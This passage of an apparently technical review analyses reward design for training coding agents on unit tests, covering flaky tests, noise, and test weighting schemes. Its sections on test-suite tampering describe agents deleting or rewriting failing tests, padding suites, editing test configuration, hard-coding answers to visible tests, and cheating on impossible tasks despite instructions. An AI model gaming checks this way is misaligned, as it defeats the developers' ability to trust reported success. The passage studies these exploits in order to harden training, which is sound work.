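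The first edit is an exception if the system sets the starting potential to 0 from the task's labels instead of measuring it. Later measurements are lower by 0.035 on average, or 0.007 after weighting, and the first edit's reward drops by that full amount. The loss is a seventh of what a genuine fix earns, and an agent that never edits avoids it.

### When they don't cancel

A reward that counts gains and ignores losses also rewards noise. In the example, each rerun of the tests on unchanged code adds an average gain of 0.28 tests. About 14 trivial edits, such as adding comments, would therefore bring as much reward as fixing all four fail-to-pass tests. The agent doesn't need to know which tests are flaky, because rollouts with more edits receive more reward on average.

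Caps on the step rewards cause the opposite error when many tests fail together. Suppose a slow server makes 30 acceptance tests fail in one run, and they all pass in the next. With *SWE-MILE*'s caps for whole repositories, the two changes count as −6 and +3, so the agent loses 0.3 in total for a slowdown it did not cause. If this happens in one test run out of 20, a rollout with 26 runs loses about 0.4 on average, and the loss grows with the number of edits.

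An agent can also gain reward by choosing when to stop if the developer keeps the final potential. Suppose its fix contains a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first, and passes the required test half the time. If the agent can see the hidden result, it could make trivial edits until the test passes and then submit. It would get a pass within three runs 87.5% of the time, although the code would be no better than after the first run. Hiding the results or rerunning the tests after submission removes most of this opportunity, and *SWE-MILE* does both.

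The potential may also depend on a condition of the machine that the system leaves out of the state. For example, a test may time out on its first run while downloading data, then pass on later runs because the data is on disk. Suppose the system tests each edit in a new sandbox without the data, once right after the edit and again just before the next one. The second run scores higher than the first on the same code, so the next edit starts from an inflated value and appears to make the code worse. These apparent losses accumulate over the edits and don't cancel.

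Reusing one measurement removes this drift from the total. A warm-up run before the one that counts would also help. *REAP* (2026) recommends such a run to absorb temporary infrastructure failures. However, if the developer keeps the final potential, the agent can still gain by leaving the machine in a favourable condition.

### Experiments with noisy test rewards

Controlled experiments suggest that training tolerates a good deal of random error, but the result depends on which errors occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests that the finished program passed. During training they flipped test results at random, from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and then evaluated the models on 90 other problems with correct results.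 At a flip rate of 10%, the final scores were:

| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests in all rollouts of a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test in all rollouts of a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests in one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in that group, but at a rate of 10% this does little harm because nine correct groups outweigh each reversed one. In a longer series of runs with Qwen3 8B, flipping up to 20% of groups reduced performance by less than 1 percentage point on average, and flipping 30% reduced it by 2 points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and most of the other settings in the table have only one or two training runs.

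Flaky tests probably resemble the more harmful patterns, because each rollout has its own test run. A timing failure affects one result, and an overloaded machine can affect every test in one rollout. Only something like a server outage would affect the same test across a whole group. Most flaky tests also mainly reject working code, while the flips by Plesner and colleagues turn failures into passes as often as the reverse. And the same test usually stays flaky throughout training, whereas Plesner and colleagues chose new errors each time a problem came up.

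Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a pass-or-fail reward mathematically. Let J be the probability that a correct solution receives the reward minus the probability that an incorrect one does. In their model, GRPO moves towards correct solutions when J is positive, makes no progress when J is 0, and moves towards incorrect ones when J is negative. Training also changed direction at J = 0 in experiments on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. In the example with four flaky tests, correct solutions pass 66% of the time and incorrect ones almost never do, so J is about 0.66 and training still moves towards correct solutions.

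The slowdown is greatest near the end of training. The model's error rate eventually falls as 1/t² without false failures, where t is training time, but only as 1/t with them. Once nearly every solution is correct, rewards without false failures hardly vary within a group, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the few real failures. Flaky tests keep the rewards varying, which weakens this amplification.

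Slower learning can produce a worse model when the training budget is fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists results by Rad and colleagues at J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most reward errors were rejections of correct solutions and 14.6 when most were acceptances of incorrect ones, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

The survey also finds that errors the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous than random ones. In one experiment, the success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Most flaky failures are random, but under a gains-only reward the agent can exploit them by making trivial edits that trigger new test runs.

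Plesner et al. and Rad et al. score only the finished program, so neither tests rewards for changes between intermediate states (step rewards). Step rewards are harder to measure because the difference between two measurements contains the errors of both, while the real change is often a single test out of hundreds. A model that learns well when 20% of groups have reversed rewards may therefore learn poorly from noisy step rewards.

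### Finding flaky tests before training

Repeated runs of the reference solution cost computing time only once per dataset. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a check in six fresh containers, in which two runs of the starting code must fail and four of the reference solution must pass. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and removed any task with inconsistent results. The number of runs matters, because a flaky test often passes several times in a row:

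| Failure rate of the test | Passes all 3 runs | Passes all 4 runs | Passes all 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 97% | 96% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 95% |

Running the tests 50 times for each of *SWE-MILE*'s 1,952 issue-fixing tasks would take about 200 hours of sandbox time, at its average of 7.31 seconds per run. Doing the same for its 3,675 whole-repository tasks would take about 15,800 hours. The issue-fixing tasks come from a version of SWE-rebench V2 that Prime Intellect had already filtered by running each reference fix two more times, so *SWE-MILE*'s results provide little evidence about training with many flaky tests.

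Once a developer has found a flaky test, the easiest remedy is to stop counting it. Removing the four flaky tests from the example eliminates the noise and leaves 196 pass-to-pass tests. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which describes the sandbox software that *SWE-MILE* uses, lists SWE-bench tasks from which the developers excluded single tests, and nine tasks that they skipped entirely. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) reports that three whole repositories were excluded because of flaky tests, very long test runs or build failures. Broader exclusions are simpler but remove more useful data. They also tend to remove code that deals with networks and concurrency, which an agent may particularly need to practise on.

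Cutting off the network removes one cause of random failures but can reject correct solutions. Ding and colleagues studied 11 tasks in the Go programming language, chosen because this problem was likely to occur, in which the reference fix changes a required package. They stored the packages that the reference fix needs and ran the tests offline. The reference fix passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed because they needed different package versions. In a broader sample of 59 accepted Go patches, none failed because the network was off.

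### Repeating tests during training

Some flaky tests will get through any filter, so a developer may also repeat tests during training. For problems with flaky tests, the researchers behind *Large Language Monkeys* ran the test suite 11 times and took a majority vote on whether the solution passed. Voting on each test separately works much better for the same number of runs. In the example, a correct solution fails this often:

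| Runs | Vote on the overall result | Vote on each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 27% | 11% |
| 11 | 14% | 0.1% |

Rerunning only the failed tests and accepting a pass on the second try takes less compute, because most of the test suite runs only once. This reduces false failures from 34% to 4%, but it also makes code with real intermittent bugs more likely to pass. A fix that fails half the time would pass 75% of the time instead of 50%. Allowing a second try only for tests that are also flaky on the reference solution avoids most of this problem.

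*SWE-MILE* would probably have time to run the tests twice after every edit for issue fixing, but not for whole repositories, where the tests already take longer than the agent's own work. Averaging runs also reduces noise slowly, because halving the standard deviation requires four times as many.

### Rollouts with infrastructure errors

When the sandbox itself fails, the developer can retry the operation or discard the rollout. *Code-A1* (2026) describes up to five attempts with 60-second waits, after which the sample gets a reward of 0. It argues that this has no effect on training because all rollouts in the group then have the same reward. That is true only if the failure hits the whole group or the other rollouts also score 0. If one correct rollout out of eight loses its sandbox, it counts as a failed attempt in training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) instead recommends reporting a failed setup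 as an error rather than as a reward of 0.

Discarding rollouts wastes the model calls already made, which can be a lot of compute after 100 turns. It can also bias training against difficult tasks, which tend to need long rollouts that are more likely to hit an infrastructure error. Fixing the machines is better where possible. The KAT-Coder team reduced disk use from a peak of about 95% to a steady level of roughly 60%, and cut rollouts lost to timeouts from 6–7% to below 1%.

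The agent can also cause a crash, for instance by filling the memory or killing a process that the sandbox needs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a training system that counts a rollout that ends this way as failed. If the system discarded the rollout instead, an agent that was about to fail could avoid the negative advantage by crashing its sandbox.

If an intermediate test run produces an error, the system can skip that measurement, compare the next one with the last that worked, and divide the change among the edits in between. The potentials still cancel, and the only drawback is less precise credit for those edits.

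## When the agent changes the test suite

The analysis so far assumes a fixed set of tests. If the system runs whatever tests it finds in the agent's workspace, the agent can change its score without touching the program. In the task with 20 tests, 16 pass, so Φ is 0.80. Deleting the four failing tests gives 16/16, or 1.00, and earns +0.20, as much as fixing the program so that all four pass. Adding 20 trivial tests that always pass gives 36/40, or 0.90, and earns +0.10. The agent can also rewrite the four failing tests to accept the faulty output, which gives 20/20.

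Adding trivial tests can raise the pass fraction but never bring it to 1. With N tests added, the fraction is (16 + N)/(20 + N), which takes 380 additions to reach 0.99. Padding the suite therefore can't earn the all-pass reward, whereas deleting the four failing tests can if the final grading also uses the edited suite. With a raw count of passing tests, deleting failures leaves the count at 16, but each trivial test added raises it. At 0.1 per test, capped at three tests per step, 20 steps of padding would earn 6.0. *SWE-MILE* uses that weight and cap but counts only the tests on a fixed list.

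Tests can also disappear by accident. If an edit leaves an error in a file that the four failing tests import, the test runner may be unable to load them. A script that counts only the reported results would then record 16/16 and reward the agent for the error.

### What happens to the guarantee

The test files belong to the repository, so they are part of the state. A potential computed from edited tests is misleading, but it is still a function of the state, and the invariance proof requires nothing more of it. What matters is whether the system takes the potential back at submission and which tests decide the final reward. With γ = 1 and a weight of 1 on the shaping reward, the totals are:

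| Repository at submission | Potential taken back, original tests decide | Potential kept, original tests decide | Potential taken back, edited tests decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| Two of four failures fixed | −0.80 | +0.10 | −0.80 |
| Four failing tests deleted | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| All four failures fixed | +0.20 | +1.20 | +0.20 |

If the system subtracts the potential at submission and grades with the original tests, deleting the failing tests is worth no more than doing nothing. The deletion adds 0.20 to the reward, but submission subtracts 1.00 instead of 0.80. Deletion still makes the potential a worse guide, because Φ stays at 1 even if the agent goes on to fix the four faults, so those fixes add no shaping reward. If training uses the return from each step, the potential acts as a baseline, and a baseline of 1 in states that usually lead to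 failure makes the updates noisier.

Keeping the final potential changes the objective, so that deleting failing tests earns more reward than a genuine partial fix, though still less than a full solution. Suppose none of four rollouts passes all the original tests. One deleted its failing tests, one got two of its failing tests to pass, and two made no progress. GRPO gives them advantages of 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so it reinforces the deletion five times as strongly as the partial fix.

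An agent that can delete tests can also easily reach Hu and colleagues' limit on this kind of distortion, which is a gap of 0.2 between success rates at their weight of 0.25. Reaching the limit requires failures that look almost complete, and the agent can produce them in any attempt by deleting the tests that fail. An agent that did only this would receive 0.25 every time, as much as a policy that solves the task in 20% of attempts and passes no tests in the rest. The agent can also attempt the fix first, then delete whatever tests still fail before it submits. This leaves the reward unchanged if the attempt succeeded and raises it if it didn't.

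If the edited tests determine the final reward, deleting the failing tests gets the same reward as a complete solution and is far easier. Potential-based shaping doesn't cause this problem, because it preserves the optimal policies under the original reward, which already include deleting the failing tests.

Crediting single steps rewards the edit directly, even if the system takes the potential back. Suppose a developer applied *SWE-MILE*'s credit rule to an editable pass fraction, and the agent submitted ten steps after the deletion. The deleting step would receive

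0.20 − 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ × 1.00 = +0.13,

while a step that changed nothing would receive −0.06. The rule passes back only about 7% of the charge at submission, so nearly all of the reward for the deletion survives.

Comparing only the tests that exist both before and after each step removes the reward for deleting failing tests, but the rewards are then no longer differences in a potential. Suppose 18 of 20 tests pass. The agent deletes a file with five passing tests, breaks the code they cover and restores the file. Each of these steps gets zero reward, because the five tests are never present both before and after it. Repairing the code then raises the fraction from 13/20 to 18/20 and gives a reward of 0.25, although the repository is back in its original state.

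### How often models alter tests

The most direct figures come from *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which reports an automated review of rollouts by Qwen-Turbo, one of Alibaba's language models, on its training tasks:

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Success rate of those rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
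| Changing the test configuration or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |

The 3.7% figure probably overstates deliberate tampering. In one published example, an agent working on Django, a Python web framework, acknowledged an instruction to leave the tests alone, then put a script for reproducing the bug in the test folder. This broke the rule but didn't change any results. Some configuration changes are also legitimate, such as skipping a test on versions of a library that lack the feature. The lower success rates suggest that these edits brought little reward in an environment the Qwen team had already hardened. But agents may also make such edits when they are stuck, so the lower rates may partly reflect harder tasks.

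Even a small share of rollouts that alter tests could matter in training. If 3.7% of rollouts do so, independently of one another, about 45% of groups of 16 contain at least one. With a reward that favours those rollouts, training would then have many opportunities to reinforce the behaviour.

Models cheat far more often when there is no honest way to pass. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so a high pass rate indicates cheating. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of another set of impossible coding problems, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When told not to cheat, they still did so on 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These rates cover cheating in general, not only changes to tests, and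 they measure behavior under unusual pressure. A training set with faulty tests creates some of the same pressure, since a correct solution may not pass.

Newer models may follow such instructions better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. But instructions alone are still a weak defence. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* found that telling agents not to replace missing software packages with fakes made this less common but didn't prevent it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small, but the result agrees with Anthropic's figures.

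### Protecting the tests

Common ways of scoring the tests stop different kinds of edit. For a program that passes 16 of the 20 original tests, they give these fractions:

| Edit | Tests found in the workspace | Fixed list, missing tests ignored | Fixed list, missing tests count as failures | Fixed list, original files restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 trivial tests | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
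| Delete four failing tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rewrite four failing tests to pass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Delete four passing tests | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Measuring the pass fraction over a fixed list of tests keeps the agent from raising it by adding easy ones. Counting missing tests as failures also removes the gain from deleting tests, or from an import error that accidentally keeps them from loading. Only restoring the original test files deals with rewritten tests. The system should restore them in the copy it uses for measurement, because restoring them in the agent's workspace would undo the agent's edits mid-task.

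Restoring the test files doesn't undo changes to other files that affect the results, such as test settings and shared helper code. In the Qwen team's review, changes to the configuration or environment were more than twice as common as changes to the tests. Restoring the configuration as well fixes this problem, but it can break a correct solution that needs a new package or setting.

Xu and colleagues keep the benchmark's tests and grading scripts in a separate evaluator. The agent's own tests only trigger CodeLift's snapshots, so an agent that weakens them gains nothing directly. At most, it changes where the rollout is divided into slices.

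*SWE-MILE* needs another safeguard because its shadow sandbox repeats the agent's actions, including any edits to test files. If an action changes a test file marked as protected, the system rejects the action, reverts the change and subtracts 0.25 from the credit for that step. The penalty is larger than the 0.2 that a complete fix earns from the test potential, so faking a complete fix would still lose the agent credit.

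The penalty doesn't always make the attempt less likely, though, because the step also receives the advantage of the whole rollout. If only one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 1, and a forbidden edit in it still gets an advantage of about 0.75. In a successful rollout, the penalty outweighs the advantage only if at most three of the other 15 rollouts fail. On hard tasks, training would therefore reinforce a forbidden edit in a successful rollout, though less than the steps around it. The edit still can't raise the score, because the system has reverted it.

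Hu and colleagues test their scoring before training begins. For every environment, they run 14 trial exploits, such as submitting empty output or a copy of the input, and each must score zero under both the final check and the progress potential. They test the potential too because they keep the final potential, so a flaw in it would change the objective as well as the guidance. The two scorers share no code, so a bug in one doesn't carry over to the other.

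The same idea would suit a test-based potential if the requirement were that no trial exploit raises Φ above its starting value, since an untouched repository can already have a pass fraction of 0.80. The four edits in the table would make a reasonable first set of exploits to try. Such trials take little effort, but they catch only exploits the developer has thought of.

Monitoring the whole rollout can catch others. During training, the Qwen team penalised rollouts that matched a list of suspicious patterns, and an automated reviewer looked for new patterns to add. Across three versions of SWE-bench, an average of 37.8% of rollouts triggered the monitor for the model trained without it, compared with 1.3% for the model trained with it. This is weak evidence about test edits, since the patterns mainly concern looking up the published fix. The same monitor was used for the penalty and the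 count, so the 1.3% wouldn't include any cheating that the agent learned to do outside the listed patterns.

### When the old tests are wrong

Sometimes a correct fix requires changing existing tests. Suppose an issue asks for a function to raise an error on invalid input instead of returning an empty result. Any existing test that expects the empty result is now wrong, and a careful programmer would update it. If two of the 16 passing tests in the example are of this kind and the system freezes them, a correct solution passes only 18 of 20 tests, a fraction of 0.90. An agent that fixes half of the failures and keeps the old behaviour gets the same fraction. For the correct solution, *SWE-MILE*'s potential would be 0.84 instead of 1, and the all-pass reward would be 0 for every correct solution.

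Datasets built from real projects avoid most of this by using the developers' updated tests. The pipeline behind the Qwen team's tasks splits each merged change into a fix and a test patch, and runs the updated tests with and without the fix. In the example, the two outdated tests become fail-to-pass tests for the new behaviour, so the starting fraction is 14/20 and a correct solution reaches 20/20. An old test that the developers broke and never updated passes before the fix and fails after it, so it is neither fail-to-pass nor pass-to-pass and does not count towards the score.

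Updated tests are still written for one particular solution. *The Verification Horizon* includes a task whose whole description is "do-while loop", although its tests also require an unrelated operator. Another task asks for code to delete a dataset, and its test expects an output message containing the developers' typo. A third reports an import that fails when an optional package is missing, but its tests check only unrelated physics calculations.

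An agent may also choose a sound design that makes other old tests obsolete. Suppose it removes an internal helper function that the developers kept, and deletes the test for that function. The test is still on the fixed list and now fails. In the task with 204 tests, *SWE-MILE*'s potential would fall by 0.1025, the full penalty for a first regression, even though no user of the program would notice a difference.

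The Qwen team filters its tasks with a language-model agent that reads the description, the code and the tests. Given the reference fix and some examples, the agent achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 91% against human labels when judging whether the instructions were clear, and 81% when judging whether the tests matched the instructions. Poor-quality tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved than among those it often solved. This matters for test-based potentials because a reward that keeps the final pass fraction has the most influence when every rollout fails, and the fraction is least trustworthy on these tasks.

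The protections also differ in how they treat an agent that correctly updates a test. A separate evaluator ignores the edit, so the agent is neither rewarded nor penalized for it. *SWE-MILE*'s rule reverts the edit and penalizes the agent if the file is protected, which teaches the agent to leave outdated tests alone. That is a bad habit for everyday work, where people who receive a code change would expect the tests to match it. For training, ignoring the edits seems better wherever the developer can keep the grading tests separate.

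Ignoring the agent's test edits doesn't teach it to write good ones, however. To reward good edits, a developer could use the same check as dataset builders, which is whether the updated tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix. This would catch tests that always pass, but it would also reject good tests for a valid design that differs from the reference.

### Code written only for the tests

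Protecting the tests doesn't ensure that the agent solves the general problem. If the agent can see the four failing tests, it can write code that checks for their inputs and returns the expected answers. The suite is intact and all 20 tests pass, so the pass fraction and the all-pass reward are both 1. Setting the terminal potential to zero can't help, because the program still gets the full original reward.

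*SpecBench* (2026) measures the problem on long programming tasks by comparing pass rates on visible tests of single features with pass rates on held-out tests. Agents did uniformly well on the visible tests, but the gap grew with task complexity. Some agents stored the visible tests' answers in lookup tables. Others wrote features that worked alone but didn't share data with one another, which may be an honest failure to see the whole design. Weaker models had larger gaps, so the problem may be worse for the small open models that researchers often train.

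Hidden tests make it harder to write code fitted to the tests, and so does a specification detailed enough for the agent to work without seeing them. In *SWE-MILE*'s whole-repository tasks, the instructions also forbid hard-coded test answers. But an issue-fixing agent can see the project's existing tests, and the Qwen team's 30% figure shows that agents often shape their code around the tests they see. That category is broad. It includes an agent that changed a date calculation after noticing which settings the tests used, which a human programmer might also have done.

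If a project has enough tests, a developer can compute the potential from some of them and reserve the others for the final reward. Suppose the agent hard-codes the four visible answers and fails the reserved tests. Subtracting the potential at submission brings its total to 0.20 − 1.00 + 0 = −0.80, the same as for an untouched repository. The reserved tests must check different behaviour, though. If they repeat the visible tests with slightly different inputs, code that is only a little more general will pass them too.

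## When tests differ in importance

The plain pass fraction counts every required test equally. Suppose a web application has ten required tests, one checking that users can't open each other's files and nine checking the wording of error messages. Fixing the access bug raises Φ by 0.1, and so does correcting a single message. *SWE-MILE* lists this among its limitations. Its potential doesn't account for the importance of each test, so two repositories can have the same potential even though one is much closer to working.

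A developer can instead give each test t its own weight wₜ:

Φ(s) = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + wₘoₘ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Setting every weight to 1/m gives the plain pass fraction again.

With fixed weights, Φ is still a function of the state, so the invariance proof holds for any choice of weights as long as the terminal potential is zero. If the final potential instead stays in the reward, the weights become part of the objective. Suppose the agent has time to repair either the access check or five of the messages. Repairing the access check raises the unweighted pass fraction by 0.1, and repairing the five messages raises it by 0.5, so training favours the messages. With a weight of 0.55 on the access check and 0.05 on each message, the gains are 0.55 and 0.25, so training favours the access check.

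These two uses need different weights. When the final value stays in the reward, a test's weight should reflect how much its failure would matter. When the terminal potential is zero, the all-pass reward already requires every test to pass, and Φ is only a baseline that reduces noise if it predicts success, so the best weights are those that make Φ predict success most accurately. In the task with 4 fail-to-pass and 200 pass-to-pass tests, that could mean ignoring most of the 200, because nearly every patch passes them.

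### What equal weights get wrong

Xu and colleagues describe three imbalances that make the pass fraction a poor measure of a patch. One is that many tests may check the same function. Python projects often use parameterized tests, which run one check on a list of inputs and count each input as a separate test. In R2E-Gym, 43.0% of tests are parameterized. Most families of parameterized tests are small, but a few are very large, and one large family can outweigh several functions with one test each. Ordinary tests overlap too, but their names don't show it.

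The second imbalance is that pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests. The third is that easy tests outnumber hard ones. Most tests in R2E-Gym pass on nearly every patch the model produces, so they add about the same amount to the pass fraction whether an attempt is good or bad.

To measure the effect on rewards, Xu and colleagues scored the same final patches by the pass fraction and by CodeLift's weights. They compared each patch with the original repository and counted a parameterized family as passing only if all its tests passed. Under the pass fraction, the average reward lost by patches that reduced the number of passing families was 3.71 times the average reward gained by patches that increased it. CodeLift's weights reduced this ratio to 1.08. Without the issues whose tests gave inconsistent results on the original code, the ratios were 3.68 and 1.08, so flaky tests explain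 very little of the difference.

The pass fraction gives a test the same value whether it breaks or gets fixed, so the ratio of 3.71 must come from the number of tests that change at once. A missing import can break dozens of tests, while the requested change often fixes only a few. A ratio of 1 isn't obviously right, because a patch that breaks dozens of functions arguably deserves a large penalty. But an agent can avoid the penalty by changing as little as possible.

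Another measurement suggests that agents learn to do this. In the run trained on the pass fraction, 58.3% of positive advantage went to patches that left the pass fraction unchanged. Such a patch gets a positive advantage when other attempts at the same issue break tests and lower the average. In the CodeLift run, 81.6% of positive advantage went to patches that raised the pass fraction. These figures are weaker evidence about the scoring rules than the two ratios, because each comes from a different model's attempts. They also cover only three batches, just before Xu and colleagues stopped the pass-fraction run because the model had become worse than before training.

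Xu and colleagues also looked at patches that gained exactly one test family. Under the pass fraction, 65.9% of the resulting rewards were below 0.05. Gains this small were less common under CodeLift, but so were gains of any size. Scores rose for 20,609 patches under CodeLift, compared with 36,778 under the pass fraction. One likely reason is that CodeLift gives no weight to a family once every sampled patch passes it.

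### Fixed weights

Researchers weighted tests long before language models could write patches. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that repairs C code by genetic search. It makes random edits, keeps the variants with the best scores and recombines them. A variant earns 10 points for passing the test that demonstrates the bug and 1 point for passing each test of existing behaviour. The score only guides the search, and a repair must pass every test. Le Goues and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, to emphasise the repair, and found that the weights worked well on their 16 programs.

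Each program had one test for the bug and usually between two and six for existing behaviour. With six, the untouched program scores 6, and a variant that fixes the bug but breaks everything else scores 10. This could easily happen with a web server that crashes on a malicious request, because a variant that ignores all requests doesn't crash. The weights would have encouraged this false repair, but in the experiment the test for the bug sent the malicious request and then asked for an ordinary page, so a server that ignored everything failed it.

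*ARJA* (2017), which describes a similar program for Java, also uses a single adjustable weight to make the initially failing tests count for more. It treats patch size as a separate objective, so the search favours the smallest patch among those that pass all the tests.

Weights can also depend on how hard each test is. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that runs three language models on each programming problem before training and records how often their solutions pass each test. It then labels each problem's tests as easy, medium or hard, and gives the hard ones more weight. Xu and colleagues adapted this method to repositories, using weights of 1, 2 and 3.

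A fixed ratio helps only as far as it keeps up with the number of tests. For the task with 4 fail-to-pass and 200 pass-to-pass tests, different ratios give these changes in Φ:

| Weight of a fail-to-pass test relative to a pass-to-pass test | Fix one test | Break one test | Fix all four, break 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain pass fraction) | +0.005 | −0.005 | −0.078 |
| 3 | +0.014 | −0.005 | −0.038 |
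| 10 | +0.042 | −0.004 | +0.083 |

With a ratio of 3, four regressions outweigh a fix, and the 200 old tests hold 94% of the total weight. The two classes have equal weight only at a ratio of 50. A ratio of 10 gave GenProg's single bug test more weight than all the other tests combined, but here it leaves the old tests with 83% of the weight. *SWE-MILE* and the harmonic mean avoid this imbalance by computing a separate pass rate for each class.

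### Weights from the agent's own patches

CodeLift sets its weights without labels or a separate calibration run. Xu and colleagues took the idea from mutation testing, in which developers judge a test suite by how many deliberately broken versions of a program it catches. CodeLift uses the agent's own attempts in place of the broken versions. For each issue in a batch, it computes the weights as follows:

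1. Run all required tests on the final patches from the eight rollouts.
2. Put patches that pass exactly the same tests into one patch group, and put tests with the same result on every patch into one test group.
3. For each test group, find the share of patch groups that fail it.
4. Divide these shares by their sum, so that the weights add up to 1. The score of a patch is the total weight of the test groups it passes.

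Xu and colleagues work through an example with five patches and six tests. Patches 1 and 4 pass the same tests, which leaves four patch groups. In the table, a tick marks a pass:

| | Patches 1 and 4 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 5 | Patch groups that fail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | ✓ | | | | 3 | 0.3 |
| Test B | | | | ✓ | 3 | 0.3 |
| Test C | | ✓ | | ✓ | 2 | 0.2 |
| Test D | | | ✓ | ✓ | 2 | 0.2 |
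| Tests E and F | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0 | 0 |
| Pass fraction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | | |
| CodeLift score | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | | |

The first four patches have the same pass fraction, but CodeLift ranks patches 1 and 4 above patches 2 and 3 because test A is harder to pass than C or D. Counting patch groups instead of patches keeps a common mistake from dominating the weights. If six of eight rollouts submit equivalent faulty patches, the tests that catch the fault gain no more weight than if only one rollout had submitted such a patch.

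Tests that agree on every final patch can still disagree on an intermediate version of the code. CodeLift splits the weight of a group of such tests equally among them, so a version that passes two tests in a group of three earns two thirds of the group's weight.

Xu and colleagues show how this changes the ranking of two real patches for pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The patches had to make three internal classes trigger a deprecation warning when used, remove those classes from a public list of names, and keep an existing function that builds blocks of data working. Three tests check the warnings, one for each class, one test checks the list, and one checks the function. Patch A added the warnings but left the list wrong and broke the function. Patch B corrected the list and kept the function working but added no warnings. Four other tests passed on every patch.

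Patch A therefore passes 7 of 9 tests and patch B passes 6. CodeLift puts the three warning tests in one group with a weight of 0.375. The list of names also gets 0.375 and the function gets 0.250, so patch A scores 0.375 and patch B scores 0.375 + 0.250 = 0.625.

Separating the two classes of test wouldn't have corrected the ranking. The issue suggests that the warnings and the list of names are fail-to-pass and the other five tests pass-to-pass. If so, the scores are:

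| Score | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass reward | 0 | 0 |
| Plain pass fraction | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Harmonic mean of the two classes | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| *SWE-MILE*'s test potential | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| CodeLift | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The harmonic mean and *SWE-MILE* correct the imbalance between the classes of test but not the repetition within a class. Three of the four fail-to-pass tests check the same behaviour, so both methods widen patch A's lead.

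Another weakness of the harmonic mean as a potential is that it stays at zero until the first fail-to-pass test passes, so breaking old tests before then does not lower it. The damage instead reduces the reward for the first fix. In a task with four fail-to-pass tests, that fix raises the score to 0.40 if the old tests all pass and to 0.33 if half of them fail. Assigning credit to single steps would then penalize the fix for damage that an earlier edit caused.

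### Difficulty and density

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in programming contests, where the model writes a complete program at each attempt. They measured how often Qwen3-8B's programs passed each test in a large collection of contest problems. A test was easy if over 80% of the programs passed it. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, and the share of easy tests grew during training.

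Their method, VeRPO, gives a test with pass rate ρ the weight

w = exp(−αρ) / (density of tests near ρ).

The numerator favours hard tests, and α controls how strongly. The denominator counts the tests with a similar pass rate, so a crowd of equally easy tests has to share its influence. To see why both parts matter, take a problem with 90 easy tests that 90% of programs pass and 10 hard tests that 10% pass. One program passes only the easy tests. Another passes all the hard ones and 30 of the easy ones. With α = 2, the value in Xu and colleagues' version for repositories, the two programs earn these shares of the total weight:

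| Weights | 90 easy, 0 hard | 30 easy, 10 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Difficulty only | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Difficulty and density | 0.17 | 0.89 |

Difficulty weights alone give each hard test about five times the weight of an easy one, but the first program still scores higher. Adding the density correction reverses the order.

In a contest, the second program is probably closer to a solution, because hard tests often check speed on large inputs and the failures on easy tests may come from one small mistake. In a repository, the 60 failed tests could represent 60 features that used to work. VeRPO wasn't designed for that case, and its density correction makes the problem worse by pooling tests by pass rate alone. If half of the attempts pass each of two unrelated tests, the tests will share their influence, even if different attempts pass each one. CodeLift would put these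 tests in separate groups because their results differ from patch to patch.

VeRPO adds the weighted score to the all-pass reward, whereas CodeLift uses only the weighted score. In both methods, a full solution gets a higher reward than any failed attempt. Under CodeLift, this is because any test that a sampled final patch fails has a positive weight, so only a full solution can score 1. But CodeLift has no separate reward for success, so it has no equivalent of Hu and colleagues' limit on how much less successful a favoured policy can be. A policy that always narrowly fails could get a higher average score than one that succeeds half the time and fails badly otherwise.

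### Credit that depends on other tests

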